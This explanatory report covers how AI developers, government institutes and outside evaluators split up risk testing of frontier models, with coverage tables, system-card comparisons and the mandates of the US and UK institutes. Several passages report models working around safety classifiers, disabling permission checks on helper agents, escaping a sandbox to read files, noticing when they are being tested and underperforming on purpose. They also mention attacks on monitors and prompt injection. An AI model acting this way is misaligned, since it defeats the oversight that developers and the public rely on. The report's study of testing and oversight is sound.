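# How developers, government institutes and third-party evaluators divide AI risk testing

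## Who tests AI models, and what it means to cover a risk

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or deceiving users. Governments and independent organisations run their own tests on many of the same models. No single authority divides the work among them. Each evaluator chooses what to test based on its own legal duties, skills, budget and access, so three may test the same model for one danger while nobody tests for another.

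The developer is the company or laboratory that trains a model. A government institute is a state body that evaluates advanced models. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside both the developer and government that tests models, whether or not the developer pays it. All three build their tests around risk domains, which are classes of harm such as cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of control (a model acting in ways that people can no longer correct or stop).

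The government institutes are young and have changed their names often. The first two date from November 2023, when the UK set up an AI Safety Institute and American officials announced their own at the AI Safety Summit in the UK, according to the wiki page EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST later announced agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned to work with the UK institute to give them feedback on their models. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK institute later became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In June 2025 the US commerce secretary renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,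 which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The network also dropped "safety" from its name that December, Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered that "Super Intelligence" be the federal term for AI, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By late October the American centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

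### What each group has that the others lack

A developer can test versions of a model that nobody else can access, such as those that are partly trained, lack safety training, or are used only by its own staff. It also has an interest in the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe pressure on safety teams to narrow what they examine, or to sign off early so that a model can launch on time. They add that even when everyone is honest, close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts, and a company may understand its model well but still fail to foresee what it will do in the outside world.

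Governments have public authority and sometimes classified knowledge. Testing whether a model gives real help with a weapon requires knowing how such weapons work, and much of that is secret. CAISSI leads the unclassified American evaluations and works with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, brought the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA into part of the secret work. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, they are to develop a secret benchmark, or standardised test, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as "frontier" models,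 the most capable class.

The government's authority to test models is weaker than it sounds, at least in the United States. The June order only encourages developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. An institute that is independent of developers can also still be subject to political influence. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties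 to the president might bring it more money. The AP also reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, though NIST lists a draft guide to one type of evaluation that is open for comment until February 2027.

Third parties bring specialist skill to AI testing. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that it built with CAISSI. The government chose the subject, chemistry. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that Scale knew how to construct a good test, while the government knew the risks and could bring the right people together.

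A third party's independence depends on who pays it and what agreements it has signed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, reserve the term for evaluators without commercial or contractual ties to the developer, and call hired contractors "second-party". Many organisations usually called third parties would not meet that definition. Thousands of people without such ties are willing to probe models, and their backgrounds are far more varied than those of any company's staff. But most can use only the public product, and companies' terms of service have often forbidden safety research on it. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection. Evaluators with deeper access usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can then influence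 the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. Evaluators therefore often give up some independence to get deeper access. One exception is the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which, according to Buck, who works there, depends little on official relationships with developers and would survive losing them.

### Kinds of test and stages of testing

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. They set it tasks, give it tools, and keep adjusting the instructions until its results stop improving, a process they call elicitation. Without elicitation, a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the international network's first guidance for third-party evaluators, which has a separate section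 on elicitation. Evaluations in the weapons domains commonly measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with what they already know.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do without being pushed toward a particular behavior. For example, evaluators might build a situation in which lying to the user would help the model finish its task, run it many times and count the lies. The situation needs to be realistic, because a model that behaves well in an obviously artificial one may behave differently in ordinary use. Tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal, can measure either capability or propensity. If a model schemes when its instructions strongly push it to pursue a goal, the test shows that it can scheme, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

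In a safeguard test, testers act as attackers to see whether a model's protections against misuse work. They try to get forbidden help from the model despite its training to refuse and the filters around it.

DualChem combines two of these kinds. Scale tested about 30 models on its 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. The models' accuracy, a measure of capability, was generally around 50%, and the best scored about 67%. Scale also examined how the models responded to questions they themselves recognised as potentially dangerous, which accuracy doesn't measure. FedScoop reported that the models answered most of these questions anyway, and that they were no less willing to answer as the risk rose and the benefit shrank.

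The kinds of test also depend on one another. A safeguard result needs to be read with a capability result, because a weak filter matters little on a model that knows nothing dangerous. A capability score is reliable only if the model was trying, which is a question of propensity. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform on purpose.

Evaluators can test a model at four stages. During training, the developer can examine successive versions of the unfinished model, but outsiders generally have nothing to test. The second stage is internal use, when the company's staff work with a model that the public has not seen. Some models are never released, but they could still be stolen or do damage inside the company's systems. Pre-deployment tests come just before release, when the developer can still change the model in response to a bad result. UK AISI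 and CAISI have found problems at this stage that developers then fixed, according to the same source.

Anyone with access to a model can test it after release, and for some models this is an outside evaluator's first opportunity. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained model, and CAISSI assessed it afterwards. Later tests are also necessary because developers adjust their models and the software around them, and users find new uses, so conclusions that were correct at launch can become outdated within weeks.

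### Coverage as a table

The statement "the institute tests for cyber risk" leaves out which model the institute tested, at what stage, and whether it measured ability, inclination or protections. Coverage therefore has at least four dimensions: the model, the risk domain, the kind of test and the stage. The table below is an invented example with two models and four domains. Model A is available only as an online service, and Model B has open weights.

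| Risk domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Capability: developer, using a set of hacking exercises. Capability: a firm the developer hired, using the same exercises, software and scoring | Capability: government institute, after release |
| Biological weapons | Capability: developer, using written questions. Capability: government institute, using practical tasks from its own biologists. Safeguard: developer | Capability: developer, using written questions |
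| Loss of control | Propensity: developer. A third party reviewed the developer's report | No test |
| Manipulation of users | No test | No test |

The second cyber test of Model A is a duplication. If the exercises omit an important type of attack, both testers miss it, and if the developer's software limits the model's performance, it does so in both tests. The institute's biological test of Model A is a replication, because different people tested for the same danger with a different method. If the two results agree, each supports the other. If the model does well on the written questions and badly on the practical tasks, evaluators have learned something about how well the written questions measure the danger.

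The line between replication and duplication is less clear in practice. If an unpaid outsider, rather than a hired firm, had rerun the developer's exercises, that would check whether the developer ran them properly and reported the scores honestly, but not whether they were the right exercises. The same rerun can be replication for one doubt and mere duplication for another, so it helps to identify the doubt before calling the work wasteful.

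Manipulation is a gap because no evaluator is responsible for testing either model for it. Model B also has a narrower gap in loss of control. The loss-of-control test of Model A does not fill that gap, because a different developer trained Model B in a different way.

The table doesn't show every gap in testing. Five of its eight boxes contain a test, but dividing each box by the three kinds of test gives 24 boxes, and the eight tests cover only six of them. For instance, nobody has tested Model A's protections against use in cyberattacks, though its cyber box contains more tests than any other in the row. Dividing the boxes again by the four stages gives 96, but not all of them are worth filling. A safeguard test of Model B, for example, has limited value because users who have downloaded the weights can remove the protections. UK AISI reports that France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators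 with limited resources to start from the decision that a result would inform and ask what finding would change it.

A table of who tests which AI risks can reveal gaps only in the risks it lists. CAISI concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also examine social harms, including addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. A table that listed only CAISI's three examples could be completely filled in without showing whether anyone tests for addiction.

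### New evidence and reviews of old evidence

In the loss-of-control row, the third party read the developer's report on Model A and ran no tests of its own. In a forum post on third-party risk assessment, Buck distinguishes fact generation, such as running tests, from evidence analysis, such as reviewing a report. UK AISI and METR, an independent evaluator, generate facts when they test models for dangerous capabilities. The researcher David Rein also generated facts when he attacked the monitors that Anthropic uses to watch its models. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was evidence analysis, as was Redwood's review of how OpenAI trains its models' written reasoning. METR has done both, so the labels describe projects rather than organisations. Buck counts public scorecards such as the FLI AI Safety Index as evidence analysis but lists them as producers, presumably because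 they write their own assessments rather than check someone else's.

Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between evaluation, which measures something, and verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, but they combine both into a single job, the audit. Buck finds it odd that people so often combine the two, and names their paper as an example. He thinks the skills probably differ, and that outsiders will need to generate only a small share of the facts behind a risk assessment, with the company reporting the rest. He also thinks people who try to break into a company's systems gain little from working in the same organisation as those who assess the overall risk.

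Buck is persuasive about skills, but his division of labour leaves most of the facts with the company, which has a conflict of interest. The proposal for audits addresses this problem. At its higher levels of assurance, auditors rely less on the company's word and check more for themselves. Reviews and tests need separate entries in an account of coverage, because a reviewer can notice that the developer never tested for some behaviour, but someone still has to run the test. Reviews can, however, reach stages of development where outsiders seldom have a model to run, as when Redwood examined a training practice at OpenAI.

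Both activities can rest on information that the reader never sees. Buck classifies METR's sabotage review as relying on Anthropic's secrets, and the capability tests by METR and UK AISI as relying on information the evaluators keep private. Evaluators have good reasons to withhold material. Fenkell says models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, and Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive weapons and cyber material. Withholding this information makes it harder to draw up an accurate coverage table. If two institutes each keep a private set of biology questions, they may have written much the same questions, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the second set replicated the first or duplicated it.

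## What developers test themselves and what they hand to outsiders

Developers run most of the tests on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house and brought in outsiders for others. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe the tests and their results. It is usually the fullest public record of who tested what, but the developer that writes it also sells the model.

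Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. A capability test of one therefore applies to both, but a safeguard test applies only to the version tested.

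### Who tested the autumn models

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's newest system card chapter by chapter. Two outside organizations, METR and UK AISI, have their own sections. UK AISI's is in the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). METR evaluated how much Mythos 5.2 could contribute to AI research and development, and also published its part separately (METR, 2026).

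The capability chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover three "tracked categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Outside tests of the same model are reported in several places. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biological misuse, and UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers hacking. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the card's account of a laboratory-automation test by Sequitur Research. For alignment, the preceding model's card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), is the clearer record, with sections on outside tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research.

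The table combines these documents and uses the September models where their testing is better documented. A dash means there is no confirmation that anyone ran the test, though someone may have.

| Risk domain | Model | In-house test | Government institute | Third party | Where the results are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Fable/Mythos 5.2 | Yes | – | – | Card |
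| Biological and chemical weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | – | SecureBio, Sequitur Research | Card, SecureBio's report |
| Cyberattack | Fable/Mythos 5.2 | Yes | – | – | Card |
| Cyberattack | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | UK AISI | – | Card, UK AISI's paper |
| Automated AI research | Fable/Mythos 5.2 | Yes | – | METR | Card, METR's website |
| Automated AI research | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | – | – | Card |
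| Misaligned behaviour | Fable/Mythos 5.2 | Yes | UK AISI | – | Card |
| Misaligned behaviour | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | UK AISI | Apollo Research | Card |
| Prompt injection | Fable/Mythos 5.1 | Yes | – | Outside red team | Card |
| Prompt injection | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | – | – | Card |
| Influence campaigns | Fable/Mythos 5.2 | Yes | – | – | Card |
| Influence campaigns | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | – |
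| Users' mental health | Fable/Mythos 5.1 | Yes | – | – | Card |
| Users' mental health | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | – | – | Card |

Both companies run their own tests for almost every risk in the table. They test whether their models could help with weapons, break into networks or speed up AI research. They also test for misaligned behaviour, for harm to users in mental distress, and for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack a model that is acting for a user. Influence campaigns are the only risk in the table for which Anthropic alone has a confirmed test. Anthropic also assesses the model's welfare, partly by interviewing it about its circumstances. The table leaves this out because it covers only harm caused by models.

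The outside columns are much emptier. UK AISI tested models from both companies for misaligned behaviour, but the table lists confirmed outside testers in biology only for OpenAI, which had two, and in AI research only for Anthropic, which had one. SecureBio has also scored another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, on its own virology test. OpenAI's missing entry for AI research matters because the company rates two of its models differently in that area. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra in the "High" tier for self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below it. Both models are rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry.

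Two rows, influence campaigns and mental health, have only in-house tests. Anthropic's September card has sections on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and OpenAI's has a mental health benchmark with simulated users. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine whether models encourage self-harm. Tests like these need no classified knowledge, so outsiders could probably run them more easily than a bioweapons test.

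A "Yes" in the table can stand for very different amounts of evidence. For biology, Anthropic asked people to work on demanding research tasks with Mythos 5.2, and graders judged their reports. In the task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, one of the exploratory tests that Turner describes, is much narrower. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Anthropic's exercise measures what people can do with the model, whereas Bio-Probe measures how well the model predicts results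 and doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

Safeguard tests complicate the table further. Anthropic's September card has a section on outside testing of its cyber safeguards, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sections of OpenAI's card on resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk or trick a model out of its restrictions. UK AISI, by contrast, ran its cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, so its results show how capable the model is but not what a member of the public could get from it.

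### How an outsider comes to test a model

The developer first chooses which domain to test, usually based on its own policies. Anthropic engages outside evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under regimes such as California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. These agreements can be narrower than readers might assume. METR's agreement with Anthropic on the autumn models was for assessing AI research and development. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) therefore warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and took no view on the model's alignment.

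The developer then chooses an organisation. Each specialism has few evaluators, so the domain often largely determines the choice. SecureBio, for instance, has virologists who can question a model by hand and recognise a dangerous answer. The work can be unpaid, as METR's was. But the company still decides whom to invite, and an evaluator without an invitation generally has to wait for the public release.

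The two sides then agree on which version of the model the evaluator will get and what information will come with it. SecureBio received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying model. One had no biological safeguards. Another lacked only the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, so that SecureBio could see whether the model itself would refuse. Others had the full protections intended for the public. If SecureBio had received only the fully protected variants, it could not have distinguished a model that lacked dangerous knowledge from one whose filter was working.

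Information from the developer can matter more to an outside evaluator than access to the model. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research capabilities. METR ran a few tests of its own to complement this material. In Buck's terms, METR mostly did evidence analysis, with some fact generation. Such work can still be good, because 212 scores show trends that no outsider could reproduce in two weeks. But METR would have had limited means of finding out if Anthropic had run a benchmark badly.

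Time is short. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and the same to Opus 5.5, on which METR ran five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra went as follows:

- October 26: SecureBio received access.
- October 30: it delivered preliminary findings.
- November 6: it received updated versions that were candidates for launch.
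- November 13: it delivered its final report.
- November 17: OpenAI released the model.

The final report on SecureBio's testing came four days before OpenAI launched the model. A serious problem in that report could have delayed the release, but OpenAI would have had little time to retrain the model and have SecureBio test it again. Most of the practical value therefore lay in the preliminary findings.

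Those findings led OpenAI to change the model. One of SecureBio's benchmarks tests whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. The versions with full protections had blocked the requests throughout, so OpenAI was not about to release an unprotected product. The fix restored a second layer of protection for cases where someone gets past the classifiers or has permission to work without them. OpenAI knew what behaviour SecureBio had objected to, so a perfect score on the same benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks. A fresh set of requests would better test whether the fix generalised.

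An outside test can also end well before the model is finished. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before release, and METR calls the snapshot it examined "Model 3 Early" in a later report. Early testing gives the developer more time to react, but the conclusions may no longer apply to the released model.

The last step is writing up the results. For the Mythos 5.2 summary, METR wrote a draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR therefore stands behind every sentence, but readers can't tell from its sign-off what the draft contained. SecureBio kept control of its methods under its arrangement with OpenAI. It published its own account two weeks after the launch, along with a fuller technical report that reviews the assessment against a transparency standard for evaluators.

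Deeper access brought stricter control over publication in METR's largest project at Anthropic, which studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had secured the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. That right is valuable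 because it lets readers know roughly where they are taking the conclusions partly on trust.

The developer's choices shape coverage at each of these points, mostly without anyone suppressing anything. If a company invites a biology specialist but no persuasion specialist, outside testing won't cover persuasion. Outsiders also can't measure a model's underlying capability if the company supplies only the version with all its safeguards on.

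### What the developers' own body wants from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, described the functions of outside assessment in an August 2025 report. These functions include designing tests in specialised domains where a developer lacks expertise and adding capacity when a company has more to test than its staff can handle.

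Both functions fit what happened this autumn. SecureBio's screening benchmark is the sort of test that takes years of biosecurity knowledge to build. It was also a busy period for developers. Anthropic and OpenAI together published at least five system cards from September 1 to November 17, and several of those covered two models or configurations.

An outside specialist who designs a new test can reveal something the developer's staff would have missed, while an outside group that only supplies extra staff may just duplicate the developer's own tests. Readers can't easily tell from a model or system card which kind of help an external partner gave.

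The Forum is the developers' own organisation, so it sees outside assessment from the viewpoint of the company that commissions it. A specialist and a temporary worker both help a developer do what it has already decided to do. Neither role requires outsiders to question the developer's results or lets them insist on a test the developer does not want. Anthropic goes somewhat further in its September card, saying that outside evaluators' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, though the company still decides how much weight to give that input.

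### Why developers keep most of the testing, and what is wrong with that

The best argument for in-house testing is that developers have more access. Before release, Anthropic reviewed Mythos 5.1's training data, examined the model's internal workings, and monitored its own staff's use of the model. The monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. These appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outsider with ten days and five tasks would have been unlikely to see behaviour that rare.

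Knowing the model also helps with testing it. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it took suggestions from OpenAI on elicitation. The developer also knows what the model was trained on. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, according to the card's change log. The revision clarified which tests the company had built after training and how one of them, a trap meant to tempt the model into breaking rules, related to the training. A model may pass a test because the test resembles its training, and outsiders can rarely find that out unless the company tells them.

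Developers can also test sooner than outsiders, because they can run tests on each new snapshot the day it exists, without negotiating a contract. METR's eleven-week project took about half a year of one person's labour to answer one question about one company. Nobody has the staff to do that for every domain and every release, and requiring it would slow releases or, more likely, make assessments less thorough.

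All of this supports letting developers run most tests, but it is a weaker argument for letting them decide what the results mean. Anthropic ran an influence-campaign test on a version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without safeguards, and the score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models from one another) and used simulated targets instead of people. These objections are technically sound, but the company could have raised them before it saw the score. Anthropic also built the test, set the threshold and ruled on the outcome, and the table lists no outside evaluator for this test.

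When outsiders judged whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, their conclusions differed from the company's. Anthropic covered this danger in its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the 5.2 card. He thinks Anthropic should have judged that the new model triggered a threshold for research automation, and points to METR's estimate that progress at the company was running at about twice its earlier pace. On biology, he accepts Anthropic's decision that the model falls short of the next threshold, but says the company should make clear what score would have crossed it. More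 in-house testing would not settle either dispute, because both are about where the threshold should be.

Developers do publish results that embarrass them. In its September card, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In the visible cases, then, the conflict of interest has not led developers to simply conceal bad results. It is more likely to affect judgements like that severity rating, which readers can do little to check.

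Testing in-house can also affect which follow-up questions a company investigates. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to see whether Mythos 5.2 recognised its alignment tests as tests, which few outsiders could do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the test transcripts this awareness scored high enough to be linked to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that number, but cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. Readers need that estimate to judge how far to trust the rest of the alignment results, and an outsider would need the same internal access to produce it.

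## How mandates set the domains of the US and UK institutes

Developers largely decide which outsiders test their models and what they test for. A government institute also has a mandate, the law, order or charter that sets out what it should test, which could direct it to risks that companies would rather not examine. The US mandate is fairly specific, and the UK one is very broad. Comparing each mandate with what the institute has published shows how much a mandate affects what an institute tests.

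### What CAISSI's mandate covers

NIST's published mandate for CAISI, the American testing centre, lists six tasks. One is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. This is traditional NIST work and concerns no particular danger.

Of CAISI's tasks, evaluation has the most influence on which risks it covers. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It must focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate doesn't define "demonstrable", but CAISI would presumably give priority to dangers that a test can show in a current model, such as writing a working attack on a piece of software, over predictions about later models. The three domains are only examples,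 so CAISI could add others without new instructions.

CAISI also assesses the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. Adoption and competition concern markets and national power, so studying them is not risk testing in the usual sense.

A separate task is to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a coding model might write secure software for most users but insecure software whenever a request mentions a certain agency. The mandate calls for this search only in adversaries' models, although someone could also plant a backdoor in an American model by tampering with its training data.

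The other two tasks are to coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and to represent American interests abroad. The second includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This task could conflict with testing, because if CAISI published a serious weakness in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite it to justify the kind of rule that CAISI is meant to oppose.

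The mandate does not mention loss of control, deception by models, the automation of AI research, bias, addiction or harm to users' mental health. It also omits nuclear and radiological weapons, which a separate American taskforce covers. It covers influence on the public only when the influence is foreign and comes from an adversary's system.

Omitting loss of control is harder to defend now than it was in June 2025, when the Commerce Department announced these tasks. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that rogue AI agents had broken into real companies by August 2026. At least one form of loss of control is therefore demonstrable in the ordinary sense of the word.

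The mandate also leaves procedure open. CAISSI does not have to test models before release, test every leading model, or publish what it finds.

### Changes of name and remit since 2023

The American institute began under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, according to the EA Crux Project, but the institute survived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and announced new priorities on June 3, 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's response, includes a statement describing the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

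That description is partly right. The institute was already organising national-security tests in cyber, biology and chemistry in November 2024, seven months before the new priorities. The larger changes were that it would also focus on adversaries' models, serve as industry's main contact in government, and resist foreign regulation.

The 2026 renaming changed less. Trump signed the order on the term "super intelligence" on September 29, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The next day, NIST edited its general page on the subject, now titled *Super intelligence*. Reuters was calling the centre CAISSI by October 12, so the new name probably dates from those two weeks.

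The centre's domains seem to have stayed the same. The opening tasks that SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, reproduced in June 2025 are almost identical to the current ones, though NIST now writes "SI" instead of "AI". Some federal agencies still used "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

Lutnick could set new priorities by announcement, and a later secretary could do the same, because the institute's tasks came from the executive branch, not from an act of Congress. In February 2026, Senator Todd Young and three colleagues introduced a bipartisan bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which the U.S. Senate referred to its commerce committee. The bill has a subtitle on the centre, whose role would be harder to change if the bill gave it duties in law.

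### TRAINS and the division of domains among US agencies

CAISSI is a small office without weapons laboratories of its own. It relies on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group in November 2024 with these initial members:

- the Defense Department, represented by its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
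- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- the Homeland Security Department, with its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. Its domains include radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

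The agencies' expertise suggests a likely division of domains, though the announcement does not assign them. The Energy Department's laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons, the National Institutes of Health in biology, and the NSA and CISA in computer attacks. Each agency contributes specialists and equipment, and together they develop tests and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers.

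TRAINS therefore pools expertise more than it assigns responsibility. Under the announcement, no agency has sole charge of a domain or has to test every important model. If the biologists were busy when a new model arrived, the taskforce could skip the biology test without breaking any published rule, and outsiders would probably not find out.

The domains named in CAISI's mandate mostly concern what people might do with a model, or how a model might affect a military balance. Bringing in more security agencies does little to cover the risks the mandate leaves out. Intelligence officers and weapons scientists are unlikely to study, for example, whether lonely users become dependent on chatbots.

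Some members also have other reasons to care about the results. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its digital and AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Its job is to give soldiers AI tools "at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). An office that buys and deploys models has a strong interest in finding their faults, but it may not welcome a finding that delays a military programme.

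### The NSA's secret cyber tests

Executive Order 14409, which called for a secret benchmark on June 2, 2026, gave CAISSI a smaller role in the most sensitive cyber testing than it has in the TRAINS taskforce. CAISSI chairs TRAINS, and the NSA is a member. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.

The benchmark is to measure models' cyber capabilities. The White House told these agencies to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so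 that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from release to the partners, which may be earlier than public release. A developer that gave the government two days would be within the terms. A developer that gave none would also be within them, because the framework is voluntary and the order rules out treating it as a mandatory licence or approval.

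The director of the NSA makes the key determination after consulting other officials. It is not entirely clear from the order's wording whether this means setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, or both. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a critique of the order by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, reads it as both. It objects that an agency that both writes the standard and judges models against it has nobody outside to catch its errors.

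Suppose the NSA sets its threshold for dangerous models too high because its benchmark leaves out an important kind of attack. It then tests a dangerous model, finds that it scores below the threshold, and has no reason to look again. Testing more models would not reveal the mistake, because every test would use the same benchmark.

The NSA knows about weaknesses and methods of attack that it cannot publish, and developers could train their models on a public benchmark. These are good reasons to give the NSA a central role and keep the test secret, but they don't justify having a single judge. The Federation suggests that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, could assess the standards while government agencies kept the final decision. It accepts that this would take extra time and resources.

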